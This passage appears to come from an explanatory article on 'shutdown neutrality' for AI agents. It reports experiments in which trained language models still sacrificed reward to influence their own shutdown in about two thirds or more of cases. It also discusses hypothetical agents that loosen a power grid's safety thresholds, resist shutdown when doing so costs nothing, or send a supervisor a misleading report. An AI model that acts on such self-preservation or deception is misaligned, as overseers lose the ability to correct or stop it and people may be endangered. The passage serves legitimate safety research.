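The new training reduced interference with shutdown in all four models, although none of its examples involved giving something up to change the odds of shutdown. The models influenced shutdown only 3% to 8% of the time when doing so would also have lowered the expected score, so the training hadn't simply made them choose at random. But in the main test they still gave something up to influence shutdown in about two thirds of cases or more, when under the theory they should never do so. They were also choosing between written options, so the test doesn't show what they would do as agents with real control over their own shutdown.

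The revision replaced earlier language-model results that had looked much better. The researchers found that those results depended partly on the order of the options, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and the options in random order.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that an agent that doesn't care how long it runs will give up valuable work. In the two-coin example, an ordinary agent would press the button and collect 4. The neutral agent collects 2 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and lose nearly half the available value. If there were ten possible run lengths and only the longest offered anything worth collecting, it would lose 90%.

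The usefulness score doesn't include this loss because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button gives it time to collect more coins.

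Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents could still be useful in the real world, where agents usually can't choose exactly how long they run. A neutral agent would treat the chance of shutdown at each moment as fixed and do its work as well as it could. The researchers plan to test this claim, which matters most for jobs where doing the work well includes staying in operation. For example, a neutral delivery robot might have no reason to make even a small detour round a truck, unless a collision would also make its results worse for a run of the same length.

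Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments don't establish this. It also depends on whether neutrality is easier to teach than good values. Thornley expects it to be, because the rule is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. If he is right, neutrality could be a useful safeguard when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The researchers haven't yet tested this, and they acknowledge that training an agent to be reliably neutral might be as hard as training it to share people's values.

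A perfectly neutral agent could still harm people while running. The electricity grid's coding agent, for example, would gain just as much by loosening the safety thresholds. Neutrality also doesn't rule out resisting shutdown when that takes no effort, although it usually takes some. And if the warehouse supervisor cancels a harmful scheme but leaves the agent on, it runs for just as long, so a neutral agent would have the same reason as before to send her a misleading report.
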